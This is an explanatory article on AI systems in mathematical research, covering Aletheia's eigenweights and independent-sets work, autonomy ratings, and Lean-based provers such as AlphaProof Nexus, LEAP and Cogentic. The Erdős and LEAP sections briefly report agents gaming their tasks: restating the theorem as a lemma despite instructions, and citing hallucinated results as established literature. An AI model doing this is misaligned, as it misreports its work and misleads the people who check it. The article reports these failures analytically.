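In October the organisers introduced negative marks, so that a wrong answer would score lower than no answer. DeepMind had also designed Aletheia to favour no answer over a wrong one. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists the five systems that took part, and Aletheia is not among them.

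### The eigenweights paper

DeepMind's main example of research without human intervention began in Tony Feng's work. In the 1950s Friedrich Hirzebruch found that certain curved spaces have simpler partners. He showed that if you calculate certain totals, such as the Euler characteristic, for a space and its partner, the ratio between the two results is the same whichever total you use. For example, a surface with *g* holes, where *g* is at least 2, has the sphere as its partner. Their Euler characteristics are 2 − 2*g* and 2, so the ratio is 1 − *g*.

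For spaces that come from number theory, the ratio is essentially a value of an L-function, a relative of the Riemann zeta function. Feng, Zhiwei Yun and Wei Zhang extended the principle in *Arithmetic volumes of moduli stacks of Shtukas* (2026). In their version, the total depends on the L-function's derivatives as well as its value, and numbers called eigenweights determine how the derivatives enter the formula. They had calculated some eigenweights but had no general formula for them.

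The people involved made three requests, one for each of three families of symmetry groups:

1. They asked Aletheia to calculate the eigenweights for groups of type A. It returned a fully correct solution.
2. They asked for type C. Aletheia adapted the same methods and was again correct.
3. They asked for type D, with the same result.

Aletheia's main tool was Atiyah–Bott localization, which replaces an integral over a space with symmetry with a sum over the points that the symmetry leaves fixed. For example, when a sphere spins about its axis, only the two poles stay fixed, and each contributes 1 to the Euler characteristic, giving the correct total of 2. On larger spaces the sum can have many terms. Aletheia's other tools, including Schur polynomials and the Murnaghan–Nakayama rule, come from algebraic combinatorics and are well suited to simplifying such sums.

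Feng, Yun and Zhang were unfamiliar with these techniques. Feng and colleagues think breadth of knowledge is one of AI's main advantages over human specialists, and this is their best example. Deep Think, using the same base model, failed on all three requests, so the model's breadth alone was not enough.

A person wrote the final paper. The mathematicians chose this on principle, because an author has to answer for everything in a paper, including whether it properly credits earlier work, and only a person can take that responsibility.

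### The independent-sets paper

The paper by Joonkyung Lee and Jaehyeon Seo divided the work differently. Physicists sometimes model a gas as particles on a network, in which two particles can't occupy neighbouring points. An allowed arrangement is called an independent set. For three points in a row, there are five of them: the empty set, each point by itself, and the two end points together. Giving the points weights *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ turns this list into the independence polynomial,

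1 + *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ + *x*₁*x*₃.

Lee and Seo wanted lower bounds on such polynomials for general networks. Deep Think proved the first inequality they needed. Lee and Seo then asked Aletheia about a harder model with two types of particle, in which particles of different types do not repel each other.

Aletheia's outline included the idea of using "dual sets". As Lee and Seo worked out the details, they found new, simpler proofs. In some places they kept only Aletheia's statement and proved it independently. Aletheia therefore supplied the plan, which Lee and Seo made rigorous. More often, mathematicians who use AI plan the argument themselves and give the model small technical questions.

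### Scales of autonomy and significance

The eigenweights and independent-sets papers are both about publishable research, but they differ in how much of the mathematics came from AI. Feng and colleagues therefore proposed two separate scales, inspired by the standard levels for self-driving cars. The scale for autonomy has three levels:

- **H, primarily human:** people produced the core mathematics, and AI made minor contributions that they could have supplied themselves.
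- **C, collaboration:** both people and AI made essential contributions.
- **A, essentially autonomous:** AI produced the core mathematics without essential human intervention.

The significance scale is the same one on which the new Erdős solutions rated 0 or 1. Level 2 covers work that a reputable research journal could publish. Level 3 is for major advances of the kind published in the five leading general journals, and level 4 is for landmarks such as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. DeepMind rates its results as follows.

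| Significance | H | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, negligible novelty | | | Erdős-652, 654 and 1040 |
| 1, minor novelty | | | Erdős-1051 |
| 2, publishable research | Arithmetic volumes; robust Markov decision processes | Independent sets; the generalisation of Erdős-1051 | Eigenweights |
| 3, major advance | | | |
| 4, landmark breakthrough | | | |

Level 2 is deliberately wide and includes most papers that professional mathematicians write, from very minor to highly influential. Feng and colleagues warn that a result at this level does not mean AI has matched human mathematicians. They rated their own results, and at the time the level 2 papers had been submitted to journals but not yet accepted.

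The autonomy scale describes who produced the mathematics in a finished result, so people may still have done other work on a result described as produced "without human intervention". In the eigenweights paper, AI found the method and the proofs, while people chose the question, decided what to ask next after each success, and wrote the paper. On FirstProof, the phrase covers every step from the organisers' text to the final document, but people still chose between the two runs. Some of the Erdős solutions needed small corrections by hand, but DeepMind still rates them A.

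The scale also leaves out how many other problems the agent failed to solve. The eigenweights result came out of a wider effort to test models on research problems, and AI made no progress by itself on most of them. Feng and colleagues write that successes are rare and that finding them may take good intuition about what AI can do. A mathematician therefore can't infer from an A rating how likely Aletheia is to solve the next problem. FirstProof is better evidence of that, because the organisers chose the questions and DeepMind reported the outcome of all ten. Feng and colleagues consider one result, the solution to Problem 7, to be of publishable quality.

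## Checking proofs in ordinary language or in a proof assistant

Aletheia's verifier approved a proof of the seventh FirstProof problem that applied a rule about finite spaces to an infinite one. A proof assistant such as Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, would have rejected that step because it accepts the use of a theorem only if the proof shows that the theorem's conditions hold. But somebody would first have had to write the problem in Lean's language, along with any definitions missing from its library.

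A natural-language verifier can read any mathematics the model can read, but it makes mistakes. The proof assistant Lean checks every step, but only for problems that somebody has formalised. According to Aarhus University, the strongest systems of both kinds are scaffolds around general-purpose models, so they differ mainly in what checks the proofs.

### What Lean needs and what it checks

The theorem about primes of the form 4*k* + 3 looks like this in Lean:

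```
theorem primes_three_mod_four :
    ∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, n < p ∧ Nat.Prime p ∧ p % 4 = 3 := by
  sorry
```

The middle line means that for every whole number *n* there is a larger prime *p* that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. The word `sorry` stands in for a missing proof. It lets an author compile a half-finished proof, but the theorem counts as proved only when no `sorry` is left.

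The flawed proof about primes of the form 4*k* + 1 relied on a false claim about prime factors. In Lean, the generator would have to state and prove this claim. No proof exists, so the `sorry` would remain however convincing the rest of the argument looked.

Lean's false acceptance rate is effectively zero for the statement as written, so an agent can retry any number of times without returning a wrong proof of it. Even a very good natural-language verifier, one that accepted only 0.2 percent of wrong drafts, would have a 99.8 percent chance of accepting at least one of 3,000 independent wrong drafts.

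### DeepMind's reason for using ordinary language

Feng and colleagues chose natural language because formal systems could not yet even state most questions at the frontier of research. These systems often lack the necessary definitions. Lean's main library, Mathlib, has over 127,000 definitions, according to Ju and colleagues, but a research question may depend on objects that only a few specialists use. To state the eigenweights problem in Lean, for example, someone would probably have to define moduli stacks of shtukas first.

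*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes DeepMind's public collection of mathematical problems in Lean, which gives some idea of how much of mathematics formal statements cover. The collection has 7,559 statements, including 1,642 open research problems. More than half are in number theory and combinatorics, where even very hard questions can often be stated in simple terms. Algebraic geometry has 180 and quantum theory has 175. Contributors also had to write 251 files of definitions and lemmas that Mathlib lacked.

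Formal systems can now handle many famous problems. In 2026, formal proofs confirmed a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse, and a solution to the Hopf problem, which concerns the six-dimensional sphere. OpenAI's formal proof about the Navier–Stokes equations used the collection's existing statement almost unchanged. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that in November Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean.

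Some of the questions Aletheia worked on now have formal versions. The collection includes several FirstProof problems, and Jiang and colleagues report that Lee and Seo later formalised their work on independent sets. DeepMind's reason was fair in February 2026 and probably still holds for many specialised fields, but it is now much weaker as a general argument against formal proof.

### How AlphaProof Nexus uses Lean

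DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus writes its proofs in Lean from the start. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes a basic agent and a full one. Both start from a Lean file that contains the theorem with `sorry` in place of the proof. Markers in the file show which parts the agent may edit, and a validator checks that the agent hasn't unsafely changed the problem.

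The basic agent works as follows:

1. Gemini 3.1 Pro thinks about the problem and edits the file.
2. Lean tries to compile the file. If it fails, the model gets the error message and edits the file again.
3. If a `sorry` remains at the end of the session, the model adds a comment on what it has learned, and the next session starts from that file.

Several copies of this loop can run at once without sharing anything. In the full agent, the copies can share unfinished proofs and call AlphaProof, the system that earned the silver-medal score in 2024. AlphaProof takes one unproved step and returns a proof, a disproof or a failure message.

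Lean only accepts or rejects a proof, so it can't show which of two unfinished proofs is more promising. In the full agent, a cheaper Gemini model therefore compares unfinished proofs for plausibility, clarity and novelty, and its rankings influence which the agent develops next. A mistake by this model can waste compute, but it can't cause the agent to accept a wrong proof.

Erdős-125 shows how the parts work together. Let *A* be the numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and *B* the numbers whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The problem is to determine whether the sums of one number from *A* and one from *B* have positive lower density, which roughly means that for all large *N* they make up at least some fixed positive share of the numbers up to *N*. Up to *N*, *A* has roughly *N*^0.63 members and *B* roughly *N*^0.5. That gives about *N*^1.13 pairs, more than enough to cover every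 number up to *N*, so counting pairs can't rule out positive lower density.

The answer is nevertheless no, because the sums leave large gaps wherever a power of 3 is close to a power of 4. For example, 3⁵ = 243 is close to 4⁴ = 256. The largest member of *A* below 243 is 121, and the largest member of *B* below 256 is 85. Their sum is 206, and any larger sum must use a number of at least 243, so none of the 36 numbers from 207 to 242 is a sum. A single gap isn't enough, so the full proof combines gaps at many scales to thin the set out.

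In a run that Tsoukalas and colleagues reproduce, the agent guessed that the answer was no and split the proof into several steps. AlphaProof proved the easier ones but failed on the main one. The model concluded that this step was too large and split it further, using one lemma to find close powers of 3 and 4 and another to establish the gap between them. AlphaProof then proved the remaining steps.

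### Nine Erdős problems out of 353

The full agent tried all 353 Erdős statements then in DeepMind's collection and proved nine, for a few hundred dollars each. The nine include both parts of a question that had been open for 56 years. They come from seven numbered problems, and two are variants of the main question.

All nine of Nexus's proofs were valid for their formal statements, so the experts only had to check that each statement matched the original problem. After Aletheia's run on 700 problems, people had to sort through 212 responses to find 13 good ones. But Aletheia used an older base model and attempted many problems that had no formal statement. The success rates, 2.5 percent for Nexus and 1.9 percent for Aletheia, are also hard to compare because nine of Aletheia's 13 solutions were already in the literature.

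In its failed attempts, the agent often moved the whole difficulty into one lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words, even when the prompt told it not to. It also described some unproved lemmas as established results from the literature, but Tsoukalas and colleagues found that it had hallucinated these results. A natural-language verifier might have accepted such a citation, but in Lean each of these lemmas still had a `sorry`, so the proof stayed unfinished.

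Tsoukalas and colleagues then ran simpler agents on the nine solved problems. The basic agent, which used only Gemini and Lean, solved all nine. The full agent was two to five times cheaper than the basic one on Problems 125 and 138, but cost about twice as much on the others. Neither AlphaProof by itself nor the basic agent with smaller Gemini models solved any.

This result is stronger evidence for simple scaffolds than DeepMind's comparison of Aletheia with Deep Think. Both tests used only problems that the more complex agent had already solved, but in this one the simpler agent solved them all. Tsoukalas and colleagues credit this to better language models as well as Lean's feedback. They didn't run the basic agent on the 344 statements that the full agent had failed to prove, so it might have solved some of those too.

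### What LEAP gains from planning and feedback

LEAP, another Google system, also uses Gemini 3.1 Pro with no special training in Lean. *LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that first writes an informal proof, translates it into Lean and corrects the Lean version using the error messages. If that fails, it plans a set of smaller lemmas and, assuming they are true, writes a Lean proof of the theorem. Lean checks that the theorem follows from the lemmas, and LEAP then tries to prove each lemma in the same way.

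LEAP keeps the lemmas in a graph that all its approaches to a proof share, so it needs to prove each lemma only once. Kung and colleagues tested it on Lean versions of 60 Olympiad-level problems, 30 in a Basic set and 30 in an Advanced set.

| System | Basic set | Advanced set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 128 separate tries | 20.0% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one try with up to 20 corrections | 36.6% | not reported |
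| LEAP without shared lemmas | 73.3% | 40.0% |
| LEAP | 83.3% | 56.7% |

LEAP solved 42 of the 60 problems, or 70 percent, with two runs at each. Kung and colleagues describe this as a rise from under 10 percent, but Gemini alone solved seven of the 60, about 12 percent, with 128 tries at each.

The second row of the table is good evidence that revising a proof in a loop works better than repeated sampling. Gemini solved nearly twice as many Basic problems by correcting one draft, with at most 21 versions, as by writing 128 unrelated drafts. Goedel-Prover-V2, a smaller model trained specifically for Lean, gained nothing from the error messages, so the benefit depends on whether the model can use them. Lean also shows exactly where a proof breaks, which a natural-language verifier may fail to do.

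LEAP still needs some informal judgement, because Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from a set of lemmas but not that the lemmas are easier to prove. A language model therefore reviews each plan. When Kung and colleagues removed this reviewer on one hard problem from the 2025 Putnam, LEAP failed to solve it in eight runs, whereas the complete system had solved it within two. In one failed run, the agent unfolded a definition, folded it back up and proposed the original theorem as a new lemma. They tested only one problem, so the result doesn't show how much the reviewer helps in general.

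LEAP also proved all nine Erdős statements that Nexus had solved, without web search or reference proofs.

LEAP solved 17 of the 30 problems in the Advanced set. Aletheia, writing in prose, earned about 92 percent of the points on the same problems. Aletheia could earn partial marks and used a different base model, but the gap is large. LEAP solved every problem in algebra and number theory. Seven of its 13 failures were in geometry, which is hard to formalise, and the other six were in combinatorics.

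### From a prose proof to a formal one

A system can also find a proof in ordinary language and then translate it for a proof assistant. The framework that Ju and colleagues published in April 2026 combines Rethlas, an agent that works in natural language, with Archon, which translates the approved proof into Lean. With almost no human involvement, the framework settled an open problem in commutative algebra that D. D. Anderson posed in 2014.

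Rethlas used a search engine that covers 13.6 million mathematical statements to find a key result by Jensen. Searching by statement suits this task better than an ordinary web search, because the agent can describe the theorem it needs without knowing who proved it. Rethlas also records its examples, counterexamples and plans. When every plan fails, it looks for what the failures have in common before making new plans.

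Archon then planned the formalisation, divided it into parts and worked through them. It had to fill substantial gaps in both the published sources and the proof that Rethlas's verifier had approved. Formalising a proof can therefore repair it as well as check it. Archon also formalised two other research-level results, one by itself and the other after a one-sentence hint from a person.

Translating an informal proof into a proof assistant's language is much harder without a scaffold. When Kung and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a correct informal proof of each Olympiad problem, it solved 20 percent of the Basic set and 3.3 percent of the Advanced set in 128 tries, the same as without the proofs.

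Aletheia's best-known Erdős result, its solution to Problem 1051, has also been through both kinds of check. *LeanMarathon* (2026) presents an agent that takes a paper and a separate list of theorems to prove. The agent formalised the paper that extends Aletheia's solution, using 8,513 lines of Lean and 111 lemmas and theorems. Such formalisation has become common. In a public record of AI contributions to the Erdős problems, Jiang and colleagues counted more formalisations than solutions by AI alone.

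### Cogentic, Aletheia2 and the Cohen–Lenstra prediction

DeepMind combined ordinary-language checking with a proof assistant in December 2026, when it published two number theory papers totaling 261 pages. Two agent systems, Cogentic and Aletheia2, did most of the work using an unreleased version of Gemini 4. Google had published six papers by Cogentic a week earlier. According to 杨 (2026), in *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论*, Cogentic wrote those six from the problem statements with no mathematician involved.

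The main theorem in the December papers concerns number systems in which unique factorisation fails. If we add √−5 to the whole numbers, for example, 6 factors both as 2 × 3 and as (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). The class group of each system measures how badly unique factorisation fails. Its 5-torsion subgroup consists of the elements for which combining five copies gives the neutral element. For √−5, the class group has two elements and only the neutral one belongs to the subgroup, so the subgroup has size 1. For √−47, the class group has five elements, and they all belong to the subgroup.

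In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted that the size of this subgroup averages exactly 2 over all imaginary quadratic fields, the number systems built from square roots of negative numbers. Cogentic proved the prediction for the prime 5, but it remains open for 7 and larger primes.

新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026) explains the main idea. Instead of describing an element *x* of the subgroup by the single condition 5*x* = 0, Cogentic paired it with a second element *y* and used two shorter conditions,

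2*x* = *y* and 2*y* = −*x*.

The two conditions are *x* + *x* − *y* = 0 and *y* + *y* + *x* = 0. Substituting one into the other gives 4*x* = −*x*, so 5*x* = 0. Each condition involves only three terms, which brings the problem closer to the case of 3-torsion, solved in 1971. Cogentic then had to show that many error terms cancel out, and did so using ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over time.

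The best previous upper limit on the total size of these subgroups, for fields up to size *X*, dated from 2000 and grew slightly faster than *X*^(5/4). The prediction requires a total proportional to *X*. Cogentic first lowered the upper limit on the average size to a power of log *X*, then to a constant, and finally obtained an average of exactly 2.

新智元 and Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture*, describe how the work was divided.

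| Contributor | Work |
|---|---|
| Cogentic | Proved the main theorems of both papers and formalised them in Lean |
| Carlo Pagano, a number theorist at DeepMind and Concordia University | Steered the agents, extracted a general method from Cogentic's proof and gave it back to them |
| Aletheia2 | Helped Pagano understand Cogentic's long output, generalise the method and edit the papers; proved a new bound for 7-torsion |

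Pagano understood the main idea only after Cogentic had finished the proof. Using his general version of the method, Cogentic found a new proof of the 1971 theorem and proved the main result of the second paper. That result implies that a positive proportion of quadratic fields have a class group whose size is divisible by 3. Aletheia2 used Pagano's version to show that the total for 7-torsion grows no faster than *X*^1.2758, a bound still well above the predicted *X*.

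新智元 calls Aletheia2 the second generation of Aletheia but does not describe its internal design, so it is unclear whether it still has a generator, a verifier and a reviser. The account of Cogentic is more detailed. A coordinator divides the problem among several provers that work independently. One group of reviewers reads each draft separately, and another compares drafts from the same round to look for shared blind spots. Both groups are told to treat every step as wrong and every citation as false until strictly proven otherwise.

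Cogentic also keeps more of its failed work than Aletheia does, judging by the published description of Aletheia. If the reviewers reject a draft but find a sound lemma in it, the system checks the lemma again and saves it in a permanent record. It also records dead ends. The coordinator is not allowed to guess the answer or favour one approach, which should prevent it from steering all the provers towards the same mistake. No ablation shows how much any of these features helps.

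The Lean formalization came after the natural-language proofs were complete. According to Faisal, the formal proofs use no axioms beyond Lean's standard three. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports that DeepMind published the papers first and wrote that it would add the Lean code "soon". Outside readers need that code to compare the formal statements with the theorems in the papers.

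### What a formal proof leaves open

A formal proof can establish the wrong theorem. Without `n < p`, the statement in the Lean example above would mean only that some prime leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. Lean would accept a proof that gives 3 as an example.

Mistakes of this kind, called misformalisations, are common. Contributors to DeepMind's collection have fixed 291 of them, and at least 83 percent arose in the translation into Lean rather than in the original problem. Sometimes the agents reveal the mistake. Nexus proved versions of two Erdős problems that used the wrong notion of density, and after the researchers corrected the statements, it proved the corrected versions too.

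A carefully checked formal statement would have prevented many of the misreadings in Aletheia's Erdős run. Lean has no ambiguous words, so the generator couldn't have picked the easier of two meanings. But somebody still has to pick the right meaning beforehand. Nexus solved a problem from the mathematician Ben Green's list for real-valued functions, and Green then explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. Nexus later settled that version too, after the researchers had found a candidate counterexample numerically. A source that states a problem incorrectly, as Erdős's 1995 paper did with Problem 75, would mislead a formaliser just as easily.

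The collection's maintainers check for misformalisation in several ways. People who know both Lean and the subject review every contribution. More than a third of the statements are simple tests or basic facts, which would probably fail if a definition were wrong. DeepMind also runs AlphaProof on the open problems, since a suspiciously easy proof or disproof often means the problem was misformalised.

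Writing the statement before anyone has a proof also helps. The formal proofs about the Jacobian conjecture and the Hopf problem used statements that were already in the collection, so nobody could have adjusted them to fit the results. The person who states the problem is then independent of the system that proves it, much as Aletheia's verifier works separately from its generator.

Citations can introduce errors into formal proofs too. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a catalogue of research papers that AI has translated into Lean, says that people still need to check both the formal statements and the wording of the major theorems that the papers cite. If a formal proof assumes a published theorem instead of proving it, misquoting that theorem can invalidate the result. Aletheia made this type of error in Problem 652, where it gave the wrong exponents.

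Lean also can't determine whether a result is new. It would have accepted Aletheia's solution to Problem 397, which repeated a contest solution from 2012. Nexus proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences, and people had to confirm that nobody had proved them before.

A formal proof also doesn't show whether a result matters. Three of Aletheia's four new Erdős solutions would still have rated 0 for significance if it had written them in Lean. A long formal proof may not help anyone understand the result. Pagano had to work through Cogentic's argument before he could turn it into a method for other problems.

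### When each kind of check works best

Natural-language checking alone is most useful when a problem depends on definitions that nobody has formalised, or when a mathematician wants ideas more than a finished proof. Lee and Seo benefited from Aletheia's outline even though they had to prove much of it themselves. Lean could not have certified that outline, and they might never have seen the idea if Aletheia had been required to produce complete formal proofs. This approach makes sense when there is little output and an expert will read it anyway.

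Formal checking alone works well for large searches in fields that Mathlib covers. An agent can make thousands of attempts at hundreds of problems, and experts need to read only the statements of the theorems it proves. Formal checking is also the only practical way to check something like the 17.4-million-line proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Nexus failed on most of the 353 Erdős statements, but people spent little time on those failures.

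Checking a proof first in natural language and then in Lean is the best choice when a result is important and somebody can state it in Lean. The natural-language stage searches widely and filters out most bad ideas, so the agent uses less compute trying to formalise false claims. Lean then catches errors that the generator and verifier share. The main drawbacks are the work of translating the proof into Lean and the risk that the translation fails.

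In the earlier example of 100 open problems, the verifier accepted 11 correct proofs and 60 wrong ones. Suppose a formaliser can translate eight out of ten correct proofs and can't repair any of the wrong ones. Lean would then certify about nine proofs, which experts could trust once they had checked the statements. The other 62 would include about two correct proofs that the formaliser had failed to translate. A mathematician would have to decide whether finding those two was worth reading the 62.
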